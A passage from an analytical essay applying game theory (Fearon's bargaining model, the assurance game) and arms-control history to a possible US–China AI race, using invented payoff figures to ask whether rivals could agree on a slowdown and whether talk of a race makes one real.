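So far we have considered only one kind of mutual restraint, but two sides can agree that they should slow down and still disagree about when to start. A leader wants to freeze AI development now, while a follower wants to catch up first. The table gives invented values for these two agreements at a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
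|---|---|---|
| Freeze now | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Freeze once level | 0 | 0 |
| Keep racing | −1.80 | −1.80 |

If cheating on a restrained rival is worth −1.00 to each side, as in the running example, both sides would keep whichever of the two agreements they made. They may still race while each waits for the other to give way. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because neither doubts that the other would keep its word.

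Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the assurance game includes disagreement over the terms of cooperation. According to Fearon, Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that such disagreements are more common in international politics than problems of cheating. Fearon thinks states usually face both, since they have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it.

In Fearon's model, two states hold out for different agreements until one concedes, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreement they chose. Let the better agreement be worth 1 a year more to each state than the worse one, and let c₁ and c₂ be what each loses per year, compared with the worse agreement, while there is none. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay in years is

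1/(r(c₁ + c₂)),

where r is the annual discount rate. If each loses 5 a year, they take an average of one year to agree when r is 10 per cent, and five years when it is 2 per cent. Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also makes holding out for better terms more attractive. In an AI race, the approach of a decisive breakthrough would have the reverse effect, encouraging a quick agreement that would be harder to enforce.

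The model also suggests that two sides could agree more easily on a slowdown of a year or two than on a permanent freeze, because the terms would matter less. Credible deadlines can help too. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired.

Fearon finds that lopsided terms are harder to enforce because the side that does worse has more reason to cheat. If the risk in the example were 12 per cent, cheating would be worth −0.20. The follower would break an immediate freeze, which is worth −0.40 to it, but would keep an agreement to stop once the two sides were level.

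A dispute over terms can look like Deadlock. Matthew Evangelista concluded that American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon thinks they were holding out for better terms. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". American officials who insist on leading China in AI may oppose any joint slowdown, or they may expect better terms later. China could test which is true by offering terms that preserve part of the American lead.

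### Whether talk of a race creates one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of saying there is one. Arbel and Tokson explain how such talk could be self-fulfilling. One country invests faster because it believes it is in a race, the other sees this as aggressive and does the same, and both then have evidence that the race is real.

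Under the decision rule, a little talk might be enough to make a side race. If talk lowers a side's estimate of the chance that its rival has assurance preferences from 70 to 50 per cent, the side's confidence falls from 56 to 40 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, it needs 44 per cent confidence to hold back, so it switches to racing.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have exaggerated China's pursuit of AGI to win contracts and avoid regulation. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, doesn't mention AGI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power to build it. The 2025 US AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", and the article reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for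 safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it describes the mechanism Arbel and Tokson propose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed, even if it isn't racing now.

Denying a real race is dangerous too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announced aim of global leadership in AI. An article for the Lowy Institute, though sceptical that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, describes Chinese developers as in dogged pursuit and not years behind. At a 20 per cent risk, a side that is 56 per cent confident in its rival's restraint holds back. If the true chance of restraint is only 20 per cent, that side can expect −2.08, compared with −1.64 from racing. It also loses any lead it could have used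 to make its AI safer.

Doubts about one race don't necessarily apply to another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction, but says that companies, most of them American, really are racing each other to AGI. Officials can also report how fast a rival is moving without claiming to know that it would never stop. Bessent made that stronger claim when he said "the Chinese won't pause," and nobody has yet tested it with an offer.
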